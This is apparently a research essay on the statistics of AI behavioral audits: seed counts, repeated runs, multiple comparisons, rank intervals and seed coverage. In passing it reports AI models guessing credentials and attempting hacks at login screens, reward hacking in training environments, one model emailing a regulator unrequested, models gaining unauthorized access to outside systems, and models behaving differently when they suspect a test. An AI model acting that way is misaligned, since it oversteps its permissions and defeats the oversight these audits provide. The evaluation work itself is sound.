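With the assumed variances, the formula gives 0.75 runs per seed if preparing a seed costs the same as a run, so the evaluator should run each seed once. If preparing a seed costs 16 times as much as a run, three runs per seed is best. Running 100 seeds three times each would then cost about the same as running 112 seeds once, and the standard error would be 8% smaller. Two runs per seed, the usual number in Anthropic's system cards, is best if preparing a seed costs about seven times as much as a run.

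Repeated runs are also more worthwhile when the two models are very similar, such as versions of one model from consecutive weeks of training. Such models may have almost the same tendencies on every seed, so most of the variance in their differences would be run noise. If only 0.005 of the variance came from the seeds and the noise stayed at 0.0225, five runs per seed would cut the standard error by 41% instead of 16%. Five times as many seeds would still cut it by 55%, but the advantage over repeats might no longer justify the work of writing them.

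An evaluator who cares only about a fixed list of tasks should use the whole budget to repeat those tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that on their coding benchmark, at the median noise level in their experiments, detecting an improvement of two percentage points takes 9 complete runs per agent, and detecting one point takes 36. Each run covers 500 tasks, so detecting the one-point improvement takes 18,000 attempts per agent.

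Finally, any claim about an individual seed requires repeats. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict of 20 responses for 92.5% of prompts. Using three responses per prompt raised this to 95%. A developer who wants to know which seeds to investigate could run every seed once, then repeat those with high or borderline scores. The developer should calculate the average from the first runs only, or choose the repeats before seeing any scores, because replacing only the high scores would pull the average down.

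Jarmak describes a case where this kind of check changed the result. In a test with only five coding tasks, one configuration led another by 0.054, entirely because of a 0.300 difference on one task. When Jarmak ran the tasks three times with each configuration, that difference disappeared and the overall lead fell to 0.0035 (95% interval −0.0005 to 0.0074). The repeats showed that the original lead came from one unusually low score, but not how the configurations would compare on other tasks.

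### Large differences need few runs

A hundred seeds can be more than enough when the difference is large. With 50 unpaired runs per model, an evaluator has 80% power to distinguish between elicitation rates of 10% and 32%. Distinguishing between 10% and 60% would take about a dozen runs per model.

Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on differences they had created themselves, using ten unusual traits such as flattery, increasing cheerfulness over a conversation, and defending inanimate objects as if they had moral worth. For each trait, they instructed a Claude model in its system prompt to behave that way and compared it with the same model without the instruction. They hid the instruction from the auditor and the judge. They generated three suites of 50 runs per model for each comparison, so the full results use 150 runs per model.

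Bloom clearly separated the altered model from the ordinary one for every trait except self-promotion, one of the ten tested. When the researchers read the self-promotion transcripts, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one, so there was almost no difference to detect and more runs would probably not have helped. Giving Bloom example transcripts of the trait barely changed the results.

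This is good evidence that a small audit can find a strong tendency. But an instruction to show a trait in every conversation is an extreme change, so the result gives little evidence about whether 50 runs could separate two well-trained models whose rates differ by a few percentage points.

*Mind the GAP* (2026) tested a less artificial difference, the effect of system prompt changes on the safety of AI agents that use tools. It used about 252 runs per model under each condition, enough to detect differences of 10 to 13 percentage points, although this calculation ignored the similarity between repeated runs of the same scenario. The large effects in the study ranged from 21 to 57 points, and 16 of the 18 comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the researchers kept only one run of each scenario, leaving about 84 per model and condition, 13 of those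 16 were still significant, and the three that lost significance had the smallest effects.

The choice of auditor can matter more than the number of runs, even when the difference is large. Gupta and colleagues gave four auditors the same scenarios to test how well each could bring out three of the traits. For increasing cheerfulness, the altered and ordinary models differed by about one point on the 1-to-10 scale when GPT-5 was the auditor, and by about six points with the others. If the scores varied equally with each auditor, detecting the smaller gap would take about 36 times as many scenarios as detecting the larger one, by the formula for the minimum detectable difference.

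## How often does noise look like a difference between models?

Almost every audit that compares many models will show some differences that are only noise. If fourteen models behaved identically, the best and worst scores in an audit with 111 seeds would typically differ by about 0.06 on the 0-to-1 scale, and a few pairs of models would usually differ significantly on an ordinary test. The range in Petri's pilot was five times as wide, so the pilot separated good models from bad ones, but it could not show which of the top few was best.

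### 364 comparisons at once

A significance test at the 5% level will find a difference between two identical models one time in twenty. That is tolerable for a single planned comparison. But Anthropic tested 14 models in the pilot and charted four dimensions. The 14 models form 91 pairs, so there were 364 possible comparisons. If no true differences existed, about 18 of these comparisons would be significant by chance.

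These false positives tend to come in clusters. Each model belongs to 13 pairs, so a single lucky score can make a model look significantly better than five others at once. On a single dimension, 14 identical models would produce four or five false positives on average, but about a fifth of audits would produce none and others would produce many more.

System cards compare fewer models but on more dimensions. Anthropic's internal audit has roughly 30, according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*. Comparing a new model with three earlier ones on 30 dimensions takes 90 tests, and about four or five of them would be significant at the 5% level even if the models were identical.

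The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 364 comparisons, a *p*-value has to be below 0.00014, and the chance of any false positive in the whole set is at most 5%. The correction makes real differences harder to find, because a difference has to be 3.8 standard errors from zero to be significant, instead of 1.96. With the values assumed in the previous section (scores with a standard deviation of 0.25 and a correlation of 0.5 between models), the smallest difference that 111 seeds can reliably detect rises from 0.066 to 0.110.

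Holm's method gives the same guarantee and never finds fewer differences. It sorts the *p*-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/364, the next with 0.05/363 and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold.

A false-discovery correction is more lenient because it allows some false positives, but it is designed to limit them to an average of 5% of the reported differences. In the usual version, by Benjamini and Hochberg, the analyst also sorts the *p*-values, finds the last position *k* at which the *p*-value is no larger than 0.05 × *k*/364, and accepts every difference up to that position. If 100 differences pass, about five of them may be false. This suits an evaluator deciding which transcripts to read next. Holm's method is better for a published claim that one model deceives users more than another, because that claim has to be reliable on its own.

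An evaluator who names one comparison in advance needs no correction for multiple comparisons. For example, a developer could decide before the audit to compare a new model with its predecessor on overall misaligned behavior, and treat all other comparisons as exploratory.

### Error bars are the wrong test

Readers often compare two models by checking whether their error bars overlap. If each model's average has a standard error of 0.024, as the assumed values give with 111 seeds, each 95% bar extends 0.047 either side of the average, and the bars overlap until the averages are 0.093 apart. But a difference of 0.066 is already significant in an unpaired test, because two independent averages are unlikely to both be far off in opposite directions. In a paired test, 0.047 is enough. If the averages were 0.06 apart, the bars would overlap by about a third of their length, yet the paired test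 would give a *p*-value of 0.01.

*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, uses the overlap rule. One of its measures of precision is the share of adjacent pairs in its ranking whose 95% intervals don't overlap. The rule is cautious, but it will treat some models as tied that a paired test could distinguish.

The rule is less safe in the other direction. If two correctly calculated 95% bars don't overlap, a single planned comparison of those models would be significant, but published charts often don't meet those conditions. Some bars show only one standard error. These stop overlapping at a difference of 0.047, which has a *p*-value of 0.16 in an unpaired test. Other bars may be too short because they were calculated as if repeated scores from one seed were independent. And a reader who scans a chart for bars that don't overlap has picked the most extreme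 of 91 pairs. For unpaired scores, 95% bars that just miss touching correspond to a *p*-value of about 0.006, far above the Bonferroni threshold for 364 comparisons.

An evaluator can avoid all this by publishing the paired difference with its own interval, as Miller recommends.

That interval also helps assess claims that two models are alike, which a non-significant difference can't establish. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The two versions had exactly the same accuracy in 145 of them, but got different questions right in 128 of those 145. Two targets with equal audit scores could likewise misbehave on quite different seeds.

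Singh recommends setting a margin in advance and calling two models equivalent only if the 90% interval for their paired difference lies entirely within it. With the assumed values and 111 seeds, that interval extends 0.039 in each direction, so no result could establish that two models are within 0.03 of each other. Anthropic has called Mythos 5's level of misaligned behavior similar to that of Opus 4.8, and found that Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 performed similarly well in Petri 2.0. Without a stated margin, these comparisons mean only that no clear difference appeared, which is a weaker claim than equivalence.

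### The lowest of fourteen scores

Even if each model's average is unbiased, the lowest of 14 averages tends to be too low, because the model in first place usually got there partly through good behavior and partly through luck. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

Noise alone would make 14 models that behave equally well get different scores. Under the assumed values, the noise that a model doesn't share with the others has a standard deviation of 0.25 × √0.5/√111, or about 0.017. The lowest and highest of 14 independent draws from a normal distribution are each, on average, 1.70 standard deviations from the center. The model that appears best would therefore score about 0.029 too low and the one that appears worst about 0.029 too high, a spread of 0.057. The spread would exceed 0.08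 in about one audit in twenty.

In the pilot, the overall scores for misaligned behavior had a spread of 0.29, far more than noise of the assumed size can explain. After correction for all 91 pairs of models, a gap on this dimension would have to exceed about 0.08 to be distinguishable from noise. The gaps between Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 and the four highest-scoring models are more than three times that size.

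The scores do not support Anthropic's claim that Sonnet 4.5 was the lowest-risk model, slightly ahead of GPT-5. Even if all 14 models were identical, the first would lead the second by about 0.008 on average. GPT-5 mini scored about the same as Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and if the three were truly equal and far enough ahead of the rest, each would have a one-in-three chance of coming first. The four worst models scored within about 0.02 of one another, and their order is just as uncertain.

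The pilot supports the weaker claim that Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 were both in the leading group. Its technical report seems to have put it that way, finding that those two models performed best overall, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*.

These calculations assume one run per seed. With five runs per seed, the expected spread among equal models would be closer to 0.048, still far larger than Sonnet 4.5's lead. The 0.08 threshold applies only to the overall score, and would be lower on dimensions such as sycophancy, where scores vary less.

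Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the winner's curse on public leaderboards, where the lucky score is too high instead of too low. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, with 173 AI systems and 500 coding tasks. They drew 268 tasks at random, with repeats allowed, and ranked all the systems on those tasks. Then they checked how far the winner's score in that draw exceeded the same system's score on the full 500 tasks. They averaged this excess over 5,000 draws and scaled it down, because small draws are noisier than the full set. (They drew fewer than 500 tasks because the ordinary bootstrap is unreliable when several systems are nearly tied.)

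The two leaders had tied at 79.2%, and the correction lowered both to 78.3%. The top score on the same leaderboard rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those increases were smaller than the 0.9-point correction.

A simpler method is to choose the winner on half of the seeds and report its score on the other half. Xu and colleagues used such splits to test their correction on 14 benchmarks, where it reduced the average error in first-place scores from 2.38 points to 0.73. Adding seeds also helps, but slowly. By their sizing rule, an audit of 14 equal models with the assumed scatter would need about 900 seeds to bring the winner's expected advantage below 0.01.

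### Intervals for ranks

Chance can reverse the ranking of two similar models without anyone noticing, because most evaluators rank them only once. Singh's main experiment compared two methods of compressing the same models, each calibrated on a random sample of text. Singh repeated the process with five different samples. Changing only the sample reversed which method scored higher in five of eight combinations of model and benchmark.

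A rank should therefore come with an interval, as an average does. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) run a paired test on every pair of models, correct the results with Holm's method, and count how many models are significantly better or worse than each model. If two of 14 models are significantly better than a given model and six are significantly worse, the interval for its true rank is 3 to 8. The correction can cover one model's comparisons at a time or all the models' comparisons together. An evaluator who plans to discuss whichever model comes first needs to correct for all of them together, which gives wider intervals.

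How often noise looks like a difference between models depends heavily on what counts as one observation. Neuhof and Benjamini analyzed 15 models on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, using 57 subjects, 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt, for a total of 570,000 answers per model. When they treated every answer as a separate observation, the ranking looked almost certain. When they averaged each model's answers within each subject and treated the 57 subjects as the observations, the intervals overlapped, and any of three models could have ranked fourth. Only the second analysis supports a claim about new subjects. An audit should likewise treat the average for each seed, or for each group of similar seeds, as one observation.

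*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) also predicts the range of ranks a model might have on a new task of the same general kind. This range would help a reader who wants to know whether the overall leader is also likely to lead in one particular type of situation.

Xu and colleagues compute rank intervals by resampling the tasks. They rank every system again on each draw and count how often each system gets each rank. On SWE-bench Verified, the two tied leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of draws, and the third-place system came first in 26.4%. Both leaders' 80% intervals ran from rank 1 to rank 6.

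When intervals overlap this much, grouping models into tiers is more honest than ranking them individually. Xu and colleagues start a tier with the top-ranked model and go down the ranking, adding each model as long as all the rank intervals in the tier still share at least one rank. The first model that breaks this rule starts the next tier. The top tier on SWE-bench Verified had 13 systems, and 12 of the 14 benchmarks they examined had more than one model in the top tier. Models in the same tier may still differ, but by too little to rank them using the available tasks.

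A very large audit can have the opposite problem, where trivial differences become statistically significant. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest testing whether two models differ by more than a chosen margin, such as two percentage points, instead of whether they differ at all. An evaluator with 2,000 seeds could do the same if they choose the margin before looking at the scores.

### When reasonable settings change the order

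Rank intervals account for random variation within a particular audit, but not for its design choices. Another evaluator who used longer conversations or a different auditor might rank the models differently, no matter how many seeds both ran.

Gupta and colleagues tested this in Bloom with models' bias toward themselves. They ranked four Claude models while varying one setting at a time, and measured the agreement between the rankings with a statistic called Kendall's *W*. To calculate it, one adds up each model's ranks across the settings and measures how far the totals are from their mean. If *S* is the sum of the squared distances, *k* the number of settings and *n* the number of models, then:

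*W* = 12*S*/[*k*²(*n*³ − *n*)]

*W* is 1 if every setting gives the same order, and 0 if the models' rank totals are all equal.

| What varied | Settings | Kendall's *W* | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of example transcripts | 0 to 4 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| Maximum conversation length | 1, 2, 5 or 10 turns | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| Evaluator's reasoning effort | Four levels | 0.38 | 0.21 |

The *p*-value is the chance that random rankings would agree at least this well. Gupta and colleagues describe the rankings as mostly robust to the number of examples and the conversation length, but more sensitive to reasoning effort. They found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased model under nearly all settings.

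That last finding accounts for most of the agreement. If Sonnet 4.5 always came last for bias and the other three models were ordered at random each time, *W* would average 0.6 + 0.4/*k* across *k* settings, which is 0.68 for five settings and 0.70 for four. The observed values of 0.66 and 0.63 are slightly lower, so there is no sign of a stable order among the other three. *W* also can't be below 0.6 if one of four models is last every time, so the value of 0.38 means that another model tied with Sonnet 4.5 or ranked below it at some level of reasoning effort.

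Bloom's result about Sonnet 4.5 is more reliable than the rest of the ranking. The experiment can't show how much of the reshuffling came from the settings, because each setting also had newly generated scenarios and conversations. Three models with similar bias would change places by chance even if reasoning effort made no difference.

In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) separated the two more cleanly by keeping the questions fixed. They tested three small open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B) on about 295 questions from each of five benchmarks related to alignment. They varied the prompt template, the number of worked examples, the temperature and the scoring method, using values that evaluators use in practice, which gave 48 combinations of settings for most benchmarks. When a combination involved random sampling, they averaged five repetitions.

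The reversal rate for each pair of models is the share of combinations that ordered the two models differently from the majority. It is 0% when all combinations agree and reaches its maximum of 50% when they split evenly.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Combinations | Highest reversal rate of any pair | Different orders of the three models, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 48 | 47.9% | 5 |
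| BBQ | Social bias | 48 | 43.8% | 4 |
| ToxiGen | Implicit hate speech | 48 | 35.4% | 5 |
| XSTest | Refusal of harmless requests | 48 | 29.2% | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social bias | 12 | 25.0% | 3 |

On XSTest, an evaluator could make the three models rank in any order by choosing the settings. When Li and colleagues kept only the more standard settings, five of the six orders were still possible on XSTest, but the reversals on CrowS-Pairs disappeared.

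Some of the reversals occur because changing the scoring method changes what the test measures. One method uses the answer the model writes, and the other compares the probabilities the model assigns to a list of possible answers. On TruthfulQA, all 12 combinations that used probabilities ranked the models in the same order, but the highest reversal rate among those that used written answers was still 36.1%.

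These rates measure sensitivity to an evaluator's choices, not sampling noise. Li and colleagues reran four standard combinations on three random 80% subsets of the TruthfulQA questions, and the order of the models never changed within a combination. Adding questions would therefore do little to settle the disagreement between combinations. Scoring alone can have a large effect. In a test by Singh, changing the rule for extracting final answers from the same model-written text raised the model's score on a math benchmark from 23.2% to 56.6%.

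The three models are small and the benchmarks are not audits, so the percentages are weak evidence about Petri. But a Petri audit involves at least as many choices, including the auditor, the judge, the turn limit and whether to allow rollback. An evaluator who tries several combinations should report all of them, because choosing one after seeing the results is another way of choosing which model does best.

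### Small differences that recur

A small difference between two models is more credible if it recurs in the same direction across audits. Under the assumed values, a gap of 0.03 in one audit with 111 seeds has a *p*-value of 0.21. If three such audits with separately written seeds each found that gap, the combined *p*-value would be 0.03. So an evaluator shouldn't dismiss a difference just because each audit was too small to establish it.

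The self-preference results are a modest example. Bloom ranked the four Claude models in the same order as an earlier test in the Sonnet 4.5 system card. Two random orders of four models would match one time in 24. The tests weren't fully independent, since Gupta and colleagues gave Bloom example transcripts that imitated the earlier test.

Agreement between dimensions is weaker evidence. In the pilot, Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average for overall misaligned behavior, sycophancy, and encouraging delusions, where it scored about 0.002. The same conversations produced all three scores, so if the auditor happened to push Sonnet 4.5 less hard in a few of them, several of its scores would fall together. Petri 2.0's main chart has 12 dimensions. If the noise in the difference between two models had a correlation of 0.6 between dimensions, agreement across all 12 would be equivalent to only about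 12/(1 + 11 × 0.6), or 1.6, independent results.

When several judges score the same transcripts, chance variation in those transcripts affects all their scores. If three judges agree, the result probably doesn't come from one judge's quirks, but another set of conversations could still reverse it. Agreement between Petri 2.0's two auditors would be stronger evidence because each held its own conversations, although both used the same seeds.

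Successive system cards offer the best chance to see whether an audit result repeats. In its own card, Claude Opus 5 was the most aligned Claude model so far, but a record score may be partly luck, a problem known as the winner's curse. Anthropic audited Opus 5 again for the September card, and it again did better than Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 on overall misaligned behavior. The second score is less prone to the winner's curse because nobody singled out Opus 5 on the basis of it. However, the two audits may share many seeds, so the second isn't a fully independent check on the choice of scenarios.

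The September card's finding that Mythos 5.1 is "a slight regression" from Opus 5 is harder to assess. With about 2,100 seeds, two runs of each and the variances assumed earlier, an observed paired difference of about 0.09 points on the 1-to-10 scale would be significant, and the audit would reliably detect a true difference of about 0.12. A slight regression could easily be real, unlike the slight margin in the pilot. The finding also concerns the audit's broadest score, a more natural choice for a planned comparison than one of the 30 or so narrower dimensions.

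Mythos 5.1 did worse than Opus 5 on some of those narrower dimensions and better on others, so the overall verdict depends on how the judge weighs different kinds of failure. If Anthropic published the average paired difference between the two models with a 95% confidence interval clustered by seed, readers could tell whether the regression is larger than chance would produce.

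## What do the seeds leave untested?

A confidence interval for an audit score applies only to the kinds of situation the seeds describe. Adding more seeds of those kinds would narrow the interval but not extend it to other kinds. Comparing two models has the same problem, because which one scores higher can depend on how many seeds of each kind the set contains.

In *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), Anthropic explains that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on "a set of evals someone built". The value of such a score depends on coverage, which is the share of the situations that matter that the seed set represents.

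An audit can miss behavior that is common in a particular situation if none of its seeds create that situation. While monitoring the training of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic noticed computer tasks that opened on a login screen but provided no username or password, which gave the model an incentive to guess common credentials such as "admin123". Anthropic then built a separate test around login screens, and every production Claude model it tested looked for credentials in 100% of runs. Mythos 5.1 also tried more serious hacks in about 20% of runs. Across the model's whole training mix, however, a classifier for clear-cut credential misuse flagged only 0.43% of episodes. The classifier used a stricter definition than the test, so its figure isn't directly comparable with the test results. An audit without a login-screen seed would miss this behavior however many other seeds it had.

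### What more seeds cannot narrow

Suppose the seeds represent a share *c* of the situations that matter, and the target's true average in those situations is *m* on the 0-to-1 scale. Its average in the remaining situations could be anything from 0 to 1, so its average over all of them lies between:

*cm* and *cm* + (1 − *c*)

If *c* is 90% and *m* is 0.02, the overall average is between 0.018 and 0.118. An unlimited number of seeds would determine *m* exactly, but the range would still be 0.1 wide. In practice nobody knows *c*, so nobody can calculate the range.

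If the seeds cover a share *c* of what matters, and two models differ by *d* in the situations covered, their overall difference lies between *cd* − (1 − *c*) and *cd* + (1 − *c*), so their order is certain only if *d* is larger than (1 − *c*)/*c*. For the gap of 0.29 between the best and worst models in Petri's pilot, the seeds would have to cover at least 78% of what matters. For a gap of 0.066, about the smallest that 111 seeds can reliably detect, they would have to cover at least 94%.

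These worst cases assume that the apparently better model behaves as badly as possible in every untested situation, while the other behaves perfectly. Real models are rarely so different, and a model that behaves well across many kinds of seed will probably behave well in many situations outside them. But that is a judgment about how behavior generalizes, which the confidence interval does not measure.

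### How seed selection changes the average

When writing seeds, Petri's developers consider edge cases and situations that may only matter for future models. Anthropic also suggests taking ideas from real incidents, other safety research and conversations with colleagues. The developers rewrite a draft seed if the auditor doesn't act on it as they intended, and they keep only the drafts that look informative.

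Dropping seeds on which trial models behaved well raises the measured rate of misbehavior. Suppose a team drafts 200 seeds, and a new model would misbehave in 5% of runs across all of them. The team drops 100 seeds on which every trial model behaved well. If the new model would have behaved well on those seeds too, its rate on the remaining 100 is 10%, twice as high even though its behavior is the same.

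Selection can also favor one model over another. In an extreme case, two models each misbehave on a tenth of the draft seeds, but never on the same ones. If the team tried the drafts on the first model and kept only those that made it misbehave, the first model would fail every seed and the second would pass them all. Trying drafts on several models from different developers reduces this bias.

Trials on older models can't reveal a failure that requires newer abilities. Anthropic had checked its training environments for computer use with older models, which weren't capable enough to find some of the ways to cheat. When it reviewed the environments again, it found that about half either rewarded hacking or left an accessible way to do it. A draft seed could look uninformative for the same reason, and a team might drop it just before models became able to fail it.

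### Why a score has no natural zero

Petri's developers concede that the number of seeds that give a target the chance to show a behavior is "largely arbitrary", and the target's average score for that behavior depends directly on that number. Suppose three of 181 seeds give the target a real opportunity to resist shutdown, and it scores 0.6 on those three and 0 on the rest. Its average is 0.010. Adding three similar seeds on which the target behaves the same way would raise the average to 0.020.

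Anthropic gives a similar warning about its much larger internal audit. The judge scores nearly every transcript on every dimension, so even a conversation about personal finance gets a score for harmful sexual content. The absolute scores on some dimensions therefore "reflect the distribution of seed scenarios", and Anthropic considers them useful mainly for comparing models.

A low average on such a dimension can come from good behavior or from a shortage of relevant seeds. An evaluator can distinguish the two by counting the seeds on which at least one target scored above the minimum. If there are only four, the average depends on behavior in only four situations.

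### How a comparison can reverse

Comparing models on the same seeds avoids relying on the absolute level of the scores, which is arbitrary. But the measured difference between the models still depends on the mix of seeds, unless that difference is the same on every kind of seed.

Suppose a seed set contains misuse seeds, in which a user asks for help with something harmful, and agentic seeds, in which the target uses tools to carry out a longer task. Lower scores are better. Model A scores 0.10 on misuse seeds and 0.30 on agentic seeds, while Model B scores 0.20 and 0.10. Each set in the table has 111 seeds.

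| Misuse seeds | Agentic seeds | Model A's average | Model B's average | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 31 | 0.156 | 0.172 | A |
| 74 | 37 | 0.167 | 0.167 | Neither |
| 50 | 61 | 0.210 | 0.145 | B |

Each model behaves the same way in all three rows. Only the author's mix of seeds changes, and none of the three mixes is obviously the right one.

A significance test doesn't protect against this. If the per-seed differences have a standard deviation of 0.25, as in the earlier examples, their average over 111 seeds has a standard error of 0.024. A's lead in the first row is well within the noise, but B's lead in the last row is 2.7 standard errors, which is significant. With a hundred times as many seeds in the first row's proportions, A's lead would be almost seven standard errors. Two very large audits with different mixes of seeds could therefore both show significant differences,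 but in opposite directions.

If *w* is the share of misuse seeds, the difference between the models is:

A − B = *w* × (0.10 − 0.20) + (1 − *w*) × (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.20 − 0.30*w*

This is zero when *w* is two thirds. It can change sign only because A is better on one kind of seed and worse on the other. If A were better on both, it would be ahead with any mix of the two. Leading in every category is therefore much stronger evidence that a model is better than leading only on average, although the model could still do worse in a category missing from the set.

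Two tests of a similar trait can give opposite results for the same model. In its behavioral audit, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more honest than earlier Claude models. But the model did worse than other recent Claude models on MASK, which tests whether a model will contradict its own stated beliefs under pressure. Mythos 5.1 was more willing to assert things it knew to be false, such as that the moon landing was faked, when a system prompt steered it that way. The audit's main deception dimension covers lies that nobody asked for. The two tests also differ in other ways, but a single honesty score that combined them would still depend on how many situations of each kind it included.

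### Results by category

The simplest remedy is to publish each model's average for each category of seed and the number of seeds in it. Readers could then apply their own weights. A company that uses a model almost entirely for coding might give agentic seeds a weight of 90%. With that weight, A in the example would score 0.28 and B 0.11, and the company would choose B whatever the original mix was.

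Weighting by usage isn't always right, because a rare situation may deserve a lot of weight if a failure there would be severe. Readers can disagree about the weights, but they need the category averages to apply their own.

A leave-one-category-out check is useful when the evaluator also wants a single overall comparison. The evaluator removes one category at a time and recalculates the difference. In this invented example, a negative difference means that A behaves better:

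| Category | Seeds | A − B in this category | A − B overall without this category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 40 | −0.06 | +0.012 |
| Flattery and delusions | 25 | −0.02 | −0.012 |
| Deception | 20 | −0.01 | −0.015 |
| Self-preservation | 14 | +0.01 | −0.017 |
| Long coding tasks | 12 | +0.12 | −0.030 |

With all 111 seeds, the difference is −0.014, so A appears slightly better. That lead depends entirely on the harmful requests, the largest category. Weighting the five categories equally would also put B ahead, by 0.008.

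The check shows that someone with fewer seeds about harmful requests could easily have reported the opposite order. It doesn't establish that B is better, because only 71 seeds remain without the harmful requests, and the difference of 0.012 is less than half a standard error.

Results by category are noisier than the overall average. With the same standard deviation of 0.25, an evaluator using twelve seeds can reliably detect only differences of about 0.20 or more, so even the gap of 0.12 on long coding tasks could be due to chance. Detecting a difference of 0.066 in each of the five categories would take about 111 seeds per category, or 555 in total. The evaluator should fix the categories before seeing the scores, because there are many ways to divide a seed set and some will make a favored model look better.

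### What changes when the wording changes

How a seed presents a situation also affects what it tests. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic gave existing seeds more specific names and locations, removed language that implied a lack of oversight, and made opportunities for misbehavior subtler and introduced them later. A few seeds needed a new premise. On Claude models, the edited seeds reduced evaluation awareness by a median of 21.7%. A classifier that flagged implausible messages reduced it by 37.2%, and the two together reduced it by 47.3%.

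Those edits also lowered several models' scores for unprompted initiative, apparently because the models missed the opportunities. Suppose a target notices the opportunity in 90% of runs and misuses it in a fifth of those, for a misuse rate of 18%. If it notices a subtler version in only 60% of runs, the rate falls to 12%, even though it behaves the same way once it notices. A judge could score separately whether the target noticed the opportunity, so that the evaluator could report the noticing rate alongside the misuse rate.

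More realistic scenarios can also raise one model's score and lower another's. Ahlqvist and colleagues had the auditor draft four versions of each action. A copy of the target criticized each version for realism, the auditor revised it, and the copy chose the version that looked most like real use. The average score for concerning behavior was higher than in ordinary Petri audits using the same 149 seeds for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but lower for GPT-5.5.

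The scenarios became longer, more gradual and less blunt for all four targets, but the targets responded differently. In the ordinary audits, much of GPT-5.5's concerning behavior consisted of drastic actions that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It took these actions when it found documented wrongdoing, received a blunt order to stand down and had no human to contact. The realistic audits never combined these three conditions, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through the available channels instead. Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harmful requests when they came from someone plausible as part of routine work.

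Part of the change could have come from the auditor drifting away from the seeds. This happened most with GPT-5.5, which took the seed's purpose into account in only about 9% of its criticisms, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. But GPT-5.5's score also fell on the seeds where the auditor stayed on topic. The size of the gap between GPT-5.5 and a Claude model therefore depends on whether the auditor acts out the seeds bluntly or subtly, and a confidence interval from either version wouldn't include that uncertainty.

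Ahlqvist and colleagues also removed 32 of Petri 2.0's 181 seeds, which either didn't work without rollback, triggered content filters, required the auditor to write part of the target's reply, or had no bearing on realism. They used all of the remaining 149 in the main comparison and a random 50 in some follow-up experiments. An ordinary confidence interval accounts for the random choice of 50 but not for the removal of the 32, which probably differ from the rest in what they test. Seeds that trigger content filters, for example, are likely to involve some of the more harmful requests.

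### The blind spots Anthropic lists

In the September system card, Anthropic acknowledges that full coverage is impossible and lists seven blind spots in its own audit:

| Blind spot | The problem |
|---|---|
| Realism | The scenarios are not a sample of real use and may unfold differently from real situations. |
| Realistic computers | Flaws in the isolated computers may reveal that the situation is a test. |
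| Very long sessions | A model may need many turns to go wrong, and the audit has limited coverage of such sessions. |
| Several agents | The auditor plays the other AI agents, which may not behave as real ones would. |
| Other languages | Most sessions are in English. |
| After a jailbreak | The audit mostly uses jailbreaks (tricks for getting around safety training) to test for misuse, not for subtler changes in behavior afterwards. |
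| Impossible tasks | The audit has some tasks that a model can't complete without breaking out of its isolated computer, but Anthropic wants many more. |

Some of these gaps are much easier to fill than others. Auditors can translate existing seeds into Hindi or Portuguese, or write more impossible tasks. The login-screen test was effectively made up of impossible tasks, since the model had no legitimate way in, and every model showed the same problem. Anthropic has since covered impossible tasks more fully. Mowshowitz's outline of the next system card, for Mythos 5.2, has a section on them separate from the behavioral audit.

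Realism is harder because nearly every seed shares the problem. Ahlqvist and colleagues showed a copy of each target model an audit transcript and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell the difference would choose the audit half the time. With ordinary Petri audits, the copy chose the audit 14% of the time for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 10% for Sonnet 4.6, 2% for Opus 4.8 and 1% for GPT-5.5. Their method raised these figures to 23%, 26%, 7% and 6%. A model may recognize a test when asked without having suspected one during the audit, so these results are closer to an upper limit on the problem.

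Better writing can't remove every sign of a test. Many Petri seeds give the target unusual authority, sensitive information or contradictory goals, and Anthropic kept these features because they bring out the behavior being tested.

If a target behaves differently when it suspects a test, the whole audit describes its behavior under suspicion. In the audit of Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts were scored as showing test awareness that shaped a choice. Cheema objects that Anthropic provides little or no estimate of the direction or size of this awareness's effect on the model's behavior. Without one, readers can't tell whether the audit scores are too low, too high or about right for real use.

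Anthropic also distinguishes between misalignment that is pervasive and misalignment that depends on context. A broad seed set should be fairly good at finding a pervasive problem, because almost any seed could reveal it, but finding a problem that appears only in one context requires a seed for that context. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic considers unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment "very unlikely". It claims only that the expected harm from context-dependent misalignment is low, and acknowledges that some forms may be "harder to find and more harmful than we expect".

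### A test that turned out to be real

A seed list could easily omit the situation that arose in several real incidents in 2026. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but because of a misconfiguration, the models were connected to the open internet.

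*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents Anthropic had found by August partly to motivated reasoning and partly to a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both tendencies in earlier system cards. So an audit can have many seeds for a dimension that the judge scores, but none that cover the situation in which that behavior causes real damage.

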